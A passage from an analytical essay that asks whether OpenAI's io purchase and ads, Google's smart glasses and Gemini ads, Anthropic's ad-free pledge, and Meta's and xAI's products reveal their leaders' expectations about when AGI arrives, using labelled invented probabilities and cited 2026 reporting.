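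So the hedging reply can explain why someone who thinks AGI will probably come by 2028 would buy io, but it doesn't easily explain why someone almost certain of it would, unless the device has value after AGI. The purchase is better evidence against extreme confidence in short timelines than against short timelines in general, and critics often treat the two as the same.

The hedge also has a practical weakness, because if AGI is late, OpenAI may need money well before the device earns much. Without new investment, the company's cash could run out in the first half of 2029. By May 2029, the device in the table would have earned $2 billion, which would cover less than two weeks of OpenAI's expected cash burn at that stage. Advertising is a much better hedge against such a shortage because it earns money sooner.

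A speaker built around AI agents also won't help much if AI disappoints people. It pays off in a narrower situation, where AI becomes good enough for many people to want an assistant in the room but stays short of AGI for years. That situation is plausible, and if OpenAI survives long enough to benefit, a successful device could be worth far more than its early profits, as the iPhone was to Apple.

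### Could the device deliver AGI to people?

Ive gave a different reason in the video announcing the deal. He said the products that connect people to this "unimaginable technology" are decades old, so "surely there's something beyond these legacy products." If AGI is coming, people will need some way to use it, and a phone may not be the best one. A device that can see and hear its surroundings could detect what someone needs without them having to type it.

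If Ive is right, people may want the device more after AGI than before, so *h* is small however soon AGI arrives. That fits Altman's view, two months before the purchase, that a huge audience would be worth more than the best model. OpenAI also has a strategic reason to make its own device, because people reach ChatGPT largely through phones whose software comes from Apple and Google, and both companies have reasons to favour their own assistants.

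The dates make the reply less convincing for someone who expects AGI very soon. In the invented example, if AGI arrived in May 2028, OpenAI would have sold about 5 million devices by then. ChatGPT already has 1.2 billion weekly users, so the device would reach at most 0.4% as many people. Almost everyone would first use AGI on a phone or computer they already owned. The device might become important later, but OpenAI could have waited to see what AGI could do before designing hardware for it, or used AGI to help with the design.

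Waiting would have had a drawback, because even a very capable AI would need factories, suppliers and people who know how to work with them, and a company can't acquire those quickly. Some hardware expertise could also help OpenAI with robots. In November 2024 it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led work on augmented-reality glasses at Meta, to run both robotics and consumer hardware, and she said she would focus on robotics first. A lab that expected AGI to arrive before it had any way of acting in the physical world might want to build that expertise early. This reasoning supports hiring hardware engineers more than it supports spending $5 billion on a company designing a speaker.

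### Does paying in shares make the purchase cheap?

OpenAI paid for io in shares, but the purchase could still have taken money from its AGI effort, because OpenAI pays for much of its computing by selling shares to investors. If investors would have paid $5 billion for the same shares, OpenAI could have used that money to rent about 190,000 GPUs around the clock for a year, at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

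Critics can argue that the form of payment supports their view, because a company that is sure AGI will soon multiply its value should be reluctant to pay in shares. Suppose that OpenAI's leaders saw a 70% chance that AGI would soon make the company worth $3 trillion, and a 30% chance that it would stay at $300 billion. They would expect a sixtieth of the company to be worth about $36.5 billion, seven times the official price. The purchase would therefore look much more expensive to them than to leaders who expected no such jump and valued the same shares at $5 billion.

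OpenAI's shares did become more valuable. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that investors were buying shares at that valuation in November 2026. A sixtieth of it is nearly $21 billion, although the shares OpenAI gave for io are now worth less than that because it has since issued many new ones. OpenAI's leaders may not have foreseen the rise, but anyone who was confident in 2025 that AGI was close should have expected something like it.

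But OpenAI also sells shares to pay for chips, and a lab that expects AGI soon may have no other way to get enough of them. Its willingness to sell shares is therefore weak evidence for the critics' argument by itself. The more relevant question is whether a sixtieth of the company was better spent on io than on more chips.

The other weakness is that giving away shares costs OpenAI's owners a lot only if AGI arrives, when they would be extraordinarily rich. That makes shares a good way to pay for insurance. The owners give up a sixtieth of the company either way, but leaders who care more about OpenAI surviving than about adding to an already enormous fortune might accept that, even if they expected AGI within three years. They might also have wanted to give Ive's engineers shares as a reason to stay.

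Overall, the purchase is somewhat stronger evidence of long timelines than the ads are. To use invented numbers again, if a lab with long timelines had a 0.3 probability of making such a purchase and a lab with short timelines had a 0.15 probability, the likelihood ratio would be 2. The ratio would be higher if the device had no use after AGI, and close to 1 if OpenAI's leaders believed Ive's case for it.

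### Google's smart glasses

In the January 2026 interview in which he called ads a tell, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that smart glasses were "one of the things I'm personally working on". People at Google DeepMind who tested an AI assistant that could see had to keep pointing their phones at things, which was awkward when cooking or finding their way around a city. Hassabis thought Google's earlier glasses had been too bulky, had poor battery life and lacked a compelling use. He now believed an assistant available on every device would provide that use, and that Google's Gemini 3 model might be good enough to make it work.

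He had just asked why OpenAI would bother with ads, and it is fair to ask him the same about glasses. He was then predicting AGI in five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036, so glasses that went on sale in 2026 would have at least four years to earn money first. Even a product as slow as the device in the table, which recovers its cost a little over three years after its first sales, would fit his forecast. His test is aimed at people who say AGI is imminent, and he wasn't saying that in January.

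His question, "why would you bother?", applies better to OpenAI's device than to its ads. The ads may well have paid for themselves within a year, whereas the device will earn nothing until at least 2027. But using the device as his example would have drawn attention to his own glasses.

Google announced its partnership with the eyewear company Warby Parker on 20 May 2025, according to Kopytoff and colleagues, a day before OpenAI announced the io deal. The two companies made similar moves in the same week, although their leaders described different AGI timelines in public. Competition explains this at least as well as private agreement between OpenAI's leaders and Hassabis, which a critic could infer. If people start talking to AI through glasses and speakers, a lab without such devices could lose users to the companies that make them, and it would worry about that whether it expected AGI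 in three years or ten.

Google also took on less risk than OpenAI. Samsung engineered the glasses, and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed them. Google contributed Gemini and the software and didn't have to buy a hardware start-up. It also makes large profits from its other businesses, so a failure would hurt it much less than it would hurt OpenAI.

Hassabis had hoped that people would start to see the glasses by the summer, but Google didn't open pre-orders until 12 November (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). The glasses have a starting price of $395 and a release date of 10 December (Mehta, 2026, *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*). They have a camera and work with iPhones and some Samsung and Google phones. This first version has no display, so Gemini can't show the wearer anything (Rutherford,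 2026, *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*).

By the time pre-orders opened, Hassabis had shortened his AGI forecast to two or three years. That makes the glasses seem harder to reconcile with his own question. But Google and its partners had already done most of the work, so cancelling would have saved little. A better test of his new forecast is whether Google starts another hardware project that would take five years to pay for itself.

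## Revenue plans shown to investors

Google can pay for smart glasses out of its profits, but OpenAI depends on outside investors. OpenAI's revenue reached a record $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. On that measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

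According to the LessWrong essay's reply to the critics, this dependence means that even a lab that expects AGI soon has to offer investors ads or something similar, because investors look for familiar kinds of revenue and largely ignore capabilities. On this account, an ad business can help a lab raise money even if it pays for few chips, as long as investors believe it will grow.

### Altman's answer to an investor

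On 31 October 2025 the BG2 podcast released an interview with Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The host, Brad Gerstner, founded Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owns OpenAI shares. He asked how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion, as Ma (2025) recounts in Fortune. Altman said revenue was well above $13 billion and added, as quoted by Slashdot, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer."

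He expected the money to come from ChatGPT's continued growth, from OpenAI becoming an important AI cloud (a company that rents AI and computing power to other businesses), and from its consumer devices becoming a significant business, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). He also expected AI that automates science to create enormous value.

Altman's answer fits the fundraising reply fairly well. When an investor asked about money, he mostly named the kinds of businesses that Amazon and Apple already run. Only automated science required AI far more capable than anything OpenAI was selling in 2025, and he presented it as one more source of revenue. An investor who dismissed that idea still had three other reasons to buy shares. But an executive who expected AGI in fifteen years could have given the same answer, so the exchange is weak evidence of Altman's own timeline.

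### What a launch reveals about investors

Investors' preferences can make an ad launch weak evidence about a lab's timelines, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that investors reward labs for selling ads. If they do, a lab sells ads with probability 0.9 whatever its timelines. If they don't, the probability is 0.5 for a lab with long timelines and 0.1 for a lab with short ones. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability is 0.82 for a lab with long timelines and 0.74 for a lab with short ones. The likelihood ratio favoring long timelines is therefore about 1.1, compared with 5 if investors didn't care about ads.

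The launch is much better evidence about whether investors reward ads than about the lab's timeline. Averaged over short and long timelines, which the observer considers equally likely, the probability that a lab sells ads is 0.9 if investors reward them and 0.3 if they don't. An observer who was 80% confident that investors reward ads should be 92% confident after seeing the launch.

How far this applies to OpenAI depends on whether its investors think this way, and OpenAI's leaders seem to believe they do. Two months after showing its first ads, the company was showing investors a forecast of fortyfold growth in ad revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). It would have had little reason to do so if it thought they didn't care about ads.

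The price of OpenAI's shares also makes sense if investors expect the company to become a very successful technology business without AGI. OpenAI is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Suppose its revenue reaches the $350 billion it has projected for 2030, and the market then values it at eight times its revenue, or $2.8 trillion. Ignoring any new shares issued in the meantime, someone who bought at that valuation at the end of 2026 would have made about 22% a year, which is an attractive return for a risky company.

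An investor who took AGI seriously might pay far more. If they saw a 20% chance that it would make OpenAI worth $20 trillion by the end of 2030, that chance alone would be worth about $1.8 trillion today, even if they demanded the same 22% annual return. Yet investors have hesitated to pay $1.25 trillion. Most probably don't assign AGI that much value, although some may expect AGI but doubt that OpenAI's shareholders will be the ones to profit from it.

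The reply's point about familiar product lines is weaker. Much of OpenAI's money has come from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing and chips to AI companies. They can recover some of their investment through OpenAI's spending, so they had reason to invest whether or not ChatGPT carried ads. Anthropic had no advertising business when it raised more than $100 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). It earns its money by charging customers to use its models and by selling subscriptions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

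Investors evidently want revenue to grow and will accept several sources of revenue. OpenAI's choice of ads therefore reflects its many non-paying users as well as its investors' preferences.

### Funding rounds and the delayed listing

OpenAI completed a funding round in March 2026 with $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In June the company, then valued at $852 billion, confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to people who might buy its shares. OpenAI said it had not decided when to list, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

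OpenAI has since postponed the listing. In late June, Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026 and said safety was its priority, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published the prospectus.

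OpenAI has struggled to raise money privately. In September it asked for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares and that OpenAI reduced both figures. By early December it had secured about $11 billion of its new $20 billion target. Faisal, citing the Financial Times, reports that investors balked at the valuation and at the company's need for cash. One financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients had shown interest.

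These difficulties count against a simple version of the fundraising reply. If familiar consumer products were what persuaded investors, OpenAI should have found it easier to raise money in the autumn, when its ads were earning far more, than in the spring. Investors seem to have cared more about the company's total revenue and losses, and ad revenue was too small to change either much. Still, OpenAI's leaders approved the ads before any of this happened, and they may have expected investors to be more impressed.

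The reply is also less useful if it can explain anything OpenAI does. Launching Sora might have pleased investors by promising a new business, and closing it might have pleased them by cutting losses. The investor motive is a useful explanation only if it predicts which products survive. It predicts that OpenAI would keep products with growing revenue and drop those that lost money, which is roughly what happened in 2026. But a company with long timelines that simply wanted to make a profit would do the same.

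The delay to the listing is ambiguous too. A lab that expected AGI by 2029 might want to raise money from the public as early as possible, since waiting until mid-2027 would use up much of the time it has left. But OpenAI has enough cash for now, and a lab with short timelines might also want to avoid the scrutiny of public shareholders during the years it considers most important.

### Are the forecasts too small for AGI?

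Revenue forecasts may also reveal what labs believe about AGI, since a lab that expected it by 2028 might be expected to forecast extraordinary income for 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives a forecast from 2025, broken down by product. The table shows the total and the revenue from the two newest kinds of product. Most of the rest was to come from ChatGPT subscriptions and developers paying to use OpenAI's models.

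| Year | Total revenue | Growth on the previous year | Agents | New products and free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | 131% | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| 2027 | $60 billion | 100% | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| 2028 | $100 billion | 67% | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| 2029 | $145 billion | 45% | $25 billion | $35 billion |
| 2030 | $200 billion | 38% | $25 billion | $60 billion |

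The forecast for 2029 is about 0.1% of the world economy. A company that expects to automate most cognitive work could still earn that little if its systems were doing only a small share of the work by then, at low prices. American employers spend very roughly $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits. If OpenAI's systems did a tenth of that work and OpenAI charged a tenth of what the employees had cost, it would earn $150 billion a year. Competition could easily push prices that low, and most companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. The size of the forecast is therefore evidence against a sudden economic transformation by 2029, but much weaker evidence against AGI by then.

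The pattern of growth is harder to reconcile with short timelines. Growth slows every year, as it usually does in forecasts for a successful company, and the totals show no sign of OpenAI's product becoming far more valuable in 2027 or 2028. The mix of products is odder still, because revenue from agents stops growing after 2029, while revenue from free users, through shopping commissions and possibly ads, rises by another $25 billion. Agents do people's work, so revenue from them should rise fastest as AI approaches human ability.

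OpenAI had been more optimistic about agents earlier that year. In April 2025 it expected them to bring in nearly a quarter of future revenue, according to The Decoder. It also told investors that agents and other new products together would outsell ChatGPT by the end of the decade, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029* (2025). The later forecast put agents at about 17% of revenue in 2029. The categories are imprecise, because people can also use agents through a ChatGPT subscription. Even so, someone at OpenAI who expected AGI in 2028 would probably have made a different forecast.

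#### Why a lab might leave AGI out

A company's forecast usually describes the outcome it thinks is most likely, which can be far below the average of all the outcomes it considers possible. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's leaders saw a 40% chance of earning $2 trillion in 2029 because of AGI, and a 60% chance of earning $145 billion without it. The average is about $890 billion, but they could honestly give investors the $145 billion figure because it is more likely. This explanation doesn't work for leaders who think AGI will probably transform their company's income by 2029, because they would consider the larger figure more likely.

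Companies also have legal reasons to forecast cautiously. Investors can sue over forecasts they believe were misleading, and the American law that protects listed companies from many such lawsuits doesn't cover an initial public offering. OpenAI's written figures were more cautious than Altman's spoken ones. According to The Daily Upside, he said on a podcast that the company's annual revenue could reach $100 billion in 2027. The company's 2025 forecast put revenue at $60 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. Lawyers may have made the written forecast more cautious, or Altman may have exaggerated.

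A company writing for lenders has another reason to leave out AGI. Lenders receive fixed interest and gain nothing extra if the borrower becomes very rich, so they want to know whether the company can repay the loan without AGI. But OpenAI also showed its forecasts to people buying shares, who would benefit from AGI. The company would have left AGI out of those forecasts only if it thought these investors wouldn't believe it, or if it didn't expect AGI to bring in much money in the years covered.

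#### Forecasts and actual revenue

OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is on track to exceed its forecast, which fits the claim that its forecasts are conservative. Revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which Dina says was 18% more than in the first, so the first quarter must have brought in about $5.7 billion. The third quarter brought in $10 billion, and the fourth would bring in $12.5 billion at the current run rate of $50 billion a year. The total would be about $35 billion, a sixth more than the $30 billion that OpenAI forecast in 2025.

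A cautious forecast could have been even further off for Anthropic. One that applied the slowing growth in OpenAI's table would have been far too low. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo. In the first nine months of 2026 it was about $33 billion, more than OpenAI had expected to earn in the whole year. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

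OpenAI's more recent figures have been too high. The company told investors in October that its annualized revenue for September was $20 billion below the $70 billion it had indicated earlier, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Its ad revenue for 2026 is also likely to be less than half of what it forecast. A general policy of conservatism is hard to reconcile with OpenAI underestimating its total revenue a year ahead and overestimating revenue from ads, its newest product.

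The long-range forecasts have also changed quickly. OpenAI's forecast for its 2030 revenue doubled in fifteen months. It was $174 billion in April 2025, about $200 billion later that year, more than $280 billion by February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and $350 billion by July.

From February to July 2026, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for 2030 by about 25%, and its planned spending on compute rose by about the same proportion. The two should rise together to some extent, because more compute would let OpenAI serve more customers. But they would also rise together if OpenAI first decided how much to spend and then worked out what revenue would justify it. The Information doubted that anyone could take revenue forecasts for 2030 seriously, and quoted the sceptical analyst Jim Chanos, who suggested they were "just guesses." If he is right, the forecasts are better evidence of how much money OpenAI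 wants than of when it expects AGI.

The 2025 forecast is modest evidence that the people who prepared it didn't expect AGI to transform OpenAI's business before 2030. Leaked figures that OpenAI had prepared only for its own planning would be better evidence, because a forecast meant for investors is subject to the same pressure as the products.

### Talk of AGI also attracts money

Critics contrast the labs' products with what lab leaders say about AGI, and those statements can also help to raise money. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that could design and train their successors. The essay reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software (Fortune, 2026).

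The State of Brand, a marketing publication, thought the timing was no coincidence and argued that a company seeking a valuation close to $1 trillion needs a more exciting story than a good chatbot. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called such writing "marketing gold." Similarly, when OpenAI announced its own filing a week later, Altman published a long post about the next phase of AI, arguing that no small group of companies or governments should control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

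The suspicion is reasonable, but in its essay Anthropic also called for an industry-wide pause in AI development and warned that people could lose control of AI. These are strange things to tell investors if the only aim is to sell them shares. METR later studied Anthropic and found that AI was speeding up the company's research, so at least some of what the essay described was happening.

A prospectus is a better guide to a company's beliefs than an essay, because investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models "increasingly perform our research." Anthropic also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic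 accident.

The warnings alone are fairly weak evidence. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus because mentioning one does little harm and omitting one can lead to a lawsuit. The business plan is stronger evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the core of the plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly builds better AI, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without this. A company that privately thought recursive self-improvement was decades away would be taking a serious legal risk by building its plan around it.

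Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" and playing down the danger. So the prospectus appeals both to investors who want a familiar business and to those who want to own part of a technological revolution. Anthropic raised its $100 billion with this prospectus, although at a valuation of $1.5 trillion rather than the $2 trillion people had first expected. Many investors may ignore AGI, but labs can raise money while talking about something close to it.

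Defending OpenAI's ad business as a way to raise money also gives critics a reason to discount its leaders' statements that AGI is near. If the leaders would build an ad business to please investors whatever they believed about AGI, they might make those statements to please investors too.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks an executive would forecast AGI soon with probability 0.8 if he believed it and 0.2 if he didn't. The forecast is then 4 to 1 evidence for short timelines. If the ads are 5 to 1 evidence for long timelines, and the observer started at even odds, the probability that the executive has short timelines is 44%. The observer then realises that an executive who didn't believe in AGI soon might forecast it anyway to attract money, and raises the 0.2 to 0.6. The forecast is now only 1.3 to 1 evidence for short timelines, and the ads, for the reasons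 given earlier, are only 1.1 to 1 evidence for long ones. The probability of short timelines rises to 55%.

The observer ends up near even odds both before and after allowing for investors. At first the ads and the forecast are strong evidence in opposite directions and nearly cancel out, whereas after the adjustment both are weak evidence.

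## How Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compare

OpenAI's products suggest a long timeline to AGI, while its executives' forecasts suggest a short one, and the company's need for investors could explain both. Other labs face similar pressures but have made different choices, so comparing them is another way to test the critics' argument. If ads and consumer products are signs of a long timeline, the labs whose leaders expect AGI soonest should have the fewest of them.

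The table compares five companies as of early December 2026. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI bought his social network X in 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

| Company | What a leader has forecast | Ads in the assistant | Other consumer products | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Brockman: personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI (September 2026). The charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Yes, since February 2026 | Shopping tools, a payment wallet, a planned speaker | ChatGPT subscriptions and business customers |
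| Anthropic | Amodei: Nobel-level research in several fields within two years (January 2026) | None, and a pledge to keep it that way | Few | Businesses and programmers |
| Google | Hassabis: AGI in two or three years (October 2026), which he defines as having all human cognitive capabilities | None yet in the Gemini app, but ads in AI search | Smart glasses, phones, YouTube | Advertising |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: superintelligence is "in sight", with no date (July 2025) | Chats help to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram | An agent app, an AI video feed, smart glasses | Advertising |
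| xAI | Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2027 at the latest (January 2026) | Musk announced a plan in August 2025 | X, AI companion characters | SpaceX's satellite internet and launches, plus ads and subscriptions on X |

Anthropic fits the critics' prediction, but the other companies mostly don't. Musk has given one of the earliest dates for AGI, yet he wants ads in Grok. The forecasts are also now too similar to explain much, because every leader who gives a date puts it before 2030.

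The labs' stated timelines differed more in January 2026. Hassabis then expected AGI in five to ten years, while Axios noted that his peers at Anthropic and OpenAI thought it could come as early as 2026 or 2027. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman had said AI was beginning to slip past AGI toward superintelligence. Contrary to what the critics' argument predicts, Google had the longest stated timeline of the three and no ads in its chatbot, while OpenAI had a much shorter timeline and was about to introduce them.

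Critics can reply that they never believed the stated timelines, and that OpenAI's ads show it expects AGI later than it says. That position is consistent, but it means they can't use the comparison as evidence either, because they can't dismiss executives' forecasts that conflict with a lab's products and then cite Anthropic's forecasts as support for matching its products. A fair test needs some other measure of what people at the labs believe.

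### Anthropic's pledge

In early February 2026, days before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. Users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, and advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. Anthropic gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant would look for the cause, but one that carried ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

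The company objected even to ads that are separate from the answers, as OpenAI's are, because such ads reward a company for keeping people in the chat. It added that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

Anthropic then ran Super Bowl commercials promoting Claude as ad-free. Actors playing chatbots interrupted their personal advice to pitch a product, and the slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman replied on X that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", since OpenAI had promised not to let ads into ChatGPT's answers. He said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, and that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the United States.

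As his remark about Texas suggests, Anthropic has much less to gain from ads, which makes it weaker support for the critics' argument. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. Emarketer's analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

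By a rough calculation, the pledge costs Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue. ChatGPT's ads were earning about $2 billion a year before the holidays. If Claude has about a seventh of ChatGPT's audience, as in Emarketer's American figures, and could earn as much from each user, ads would bring in about $300 million a year. According to the investor research site Sacra, 11,900 large customers spent $26.1 billion with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. That was 74% of its revenue, which puts the total at about $35 billion.

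The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid about $230 each on average. ChatGPT's ads bring in less than $2 a year per weekly user. At that rate, if ads drove away one of those smaller customers, Anthropic would have to show ads to more than a hundred other people to make up the loss. Keeping Claude free of ads therefore makes sense for a company with Anthropic's customers, whether or not it expects AGI soon.

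Most of Anthropic's growth has come from businesses that want Claude's coding abilities, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash at the end of June, Rijo reports. Its November listing raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, or more than $100 billion, according to Faisal.

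Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, similar to the $730 billion of contracts that OpenAI had signed by November. The need to pay for compute therefore can't by itself explain why OpenAI sells ads and Anthropic doesn't.

The pledge still stood in late 2026. Anthropic's prospectus never mentions advertising, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Companies normally tell investors about major new sources of income they are planning, so the omission suggests that Anthropic had no such plan for advertising in the near future. In November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company still rejected ads, but that its listing and financial commitments might put pressure on that position. In its February post, Anthropic had left some room to change its mind,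 saying it would be open about its reasons if it had to revisit the approach.

Anthropic has ruled out ads but not other consumer business, such as shopping. It said it was particularly interested in agents that handle a purchase or booking from start to finish, as long as the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. If Anthropic later takes a commission on what Claude buys, critics who count OpenAI's checkout as a sign of long timelines would have to treat that commission the same way.

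None of the reasons in the post depends on when AGI will arrive. One fits a long timeline slightly better, because the slow spread of advertising incentives is a bigger worry for a company that expects to run an ordinary business for many years. Anthropic's prospectus is decent evidence that it expects AGI soon, but its lack of ads adds almost nothing to that evidence.

### Google's move toward ads in Gemini

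Google is a better test because both its AGI forecast and its position on ads changed within a year. In December 2025, Adweek reported that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini, citing agency buyers who had seen no prototypes. Dan Taylor, who runs Google's global ads business, called the sources uninformed and said there were "no current plans" for ads in the app, according to Search Engine Journal.

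Hassabis took the same position in January, in the week he called OpenAI's ads "tells". He told Axios that Google felt no "immediate pressure" to act and would watch how people responded to ads in ChatGPT.

*Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was open to the idea by April. At the end of November, Google DeepMind had a job listing for an engineering director to build ads into Gemini. The team would develop models that use clues from several messages to infer when someone might want to buy something, then match that person with advertisers' offers. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the listing, Google changed "Ads" in the job title to "Monetization" but kept the description. Google hasn't announced when the ads will start or whether paying subscribers will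 see them.

Over the same months, Hassabis's AGI timeline shortened a lot. In January he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, according to Kahn. In May he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, partly because he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. By October he expected it in two or three years.

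Google moved toward ads during 2026 even as it came to expect AGI sooner, which is evidence against the idea that expecting AGI soon makes a lab less interested in ads. Comparing Google with itself over time is fairer than comparing it with Anthropic, because Google's main source of income and its rivals stayed roughly the same while its forecast changed.

This evidence still covers only one company over one year, and other things changed as well. OpenAI showed that people would put up with ads in a chatbot, which Hassabis had said he was waiting to find out. The Gemini app reached a billion monthly users in August (Southern, 2026, *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice*). It is also unclear how much say Hassabis has over advertising at Google, so his forecast may not reflect the beliefs of whoever approved the project.

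Hassabis's own question also applies to Google. Why would it bother with ads in Gemini if AGI is two or three years away? Google would probably do so because the ads would cost it very little. It already has advertisers, salespeople and auction systems, and Schindler suggested that ad formats from AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, could carry over to Gemini. The project could pay for itself within months, so it would be worthwhile even for a lab that expects AGI soon.

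AI Mode already carries ads, which Google says may appear below and within its answers. AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, also have ads. In January 2026, the month of Hassabis's remark, Google began a pilot called Direct Offers, which shows people deals from brands such as Gap and L'Oréal while they shop, and it has since expanded the pilot. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that in October Google changed its privacy policy so that what it learns from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape the ads in AI Mode.

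Hassabis defended this difference in January by saying that people who search show a clear intent, whereas an assistant is supposed to work on the user's behalf. That distinction is reasonable for a traditional search engine but harder to maintain for AI Mode, where people hold conversations much like those they have with Gemini.

Google could wait to put ads in Gemini because it didn't need the money. If Gemini earned as much per user from ads as ChatGPT does, a billion users would bring in less than $2 billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $265 billion in advertising revenue in 2024. Google's restraint in January is therefore weak evidence of when Hassabis expects AGI, as OpenAI's haste is for Altman.

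### Meta and xAI

Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version of it. The company was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Kahn reports that LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta, told an audience at Davos that the company's exclusive focus on large language models had contributed to his decision to leave.

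Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an ad for boots, but Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics this way. An assistant can therefore support an advertising business without showing ads itself.

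Meta is also expanding its consumer products. In September 2026 its personal agent, Muse, passed ChatGPT to top Apple's App Store ten days after launch, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). By the critics' reasoning, Meta's video feed, agent app and smart glasses should all be signs that it doesn't expect superintelligence soon.

But Meta was selling ads and making consumer apps long before it had any view on superintelligence. Nearly all its revenue comes from advertising, and it would keep that business whether it expected superintelligence in two years or never, if only to pay for the data centres. Its ads are therefore almost no evidence of when it expects superintelligence (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The same applies to the ads in Google's search engine.

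The changes such a company makes because of AI are more informative. If Meta stopped investing in its ad business, or moved its best advertising engineers to research and accepted lower profits, that would be hard to explain unless it expected AGI soon. Its spending on data centres is weaker evidence of that expectation. Better AI also helps Meta choose ads and recommend videos, so some of the spending would make sense even if Zuckerberg didn't believe what he says about superintelligence.

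xAI combines a very short stated timeline with an explicit plan for ads. In August 2025 Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. He said xAI had concentrated on making Grok intelligent and now had to think about paying for its expensive GPUs. Five months later he predicted at Davos that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

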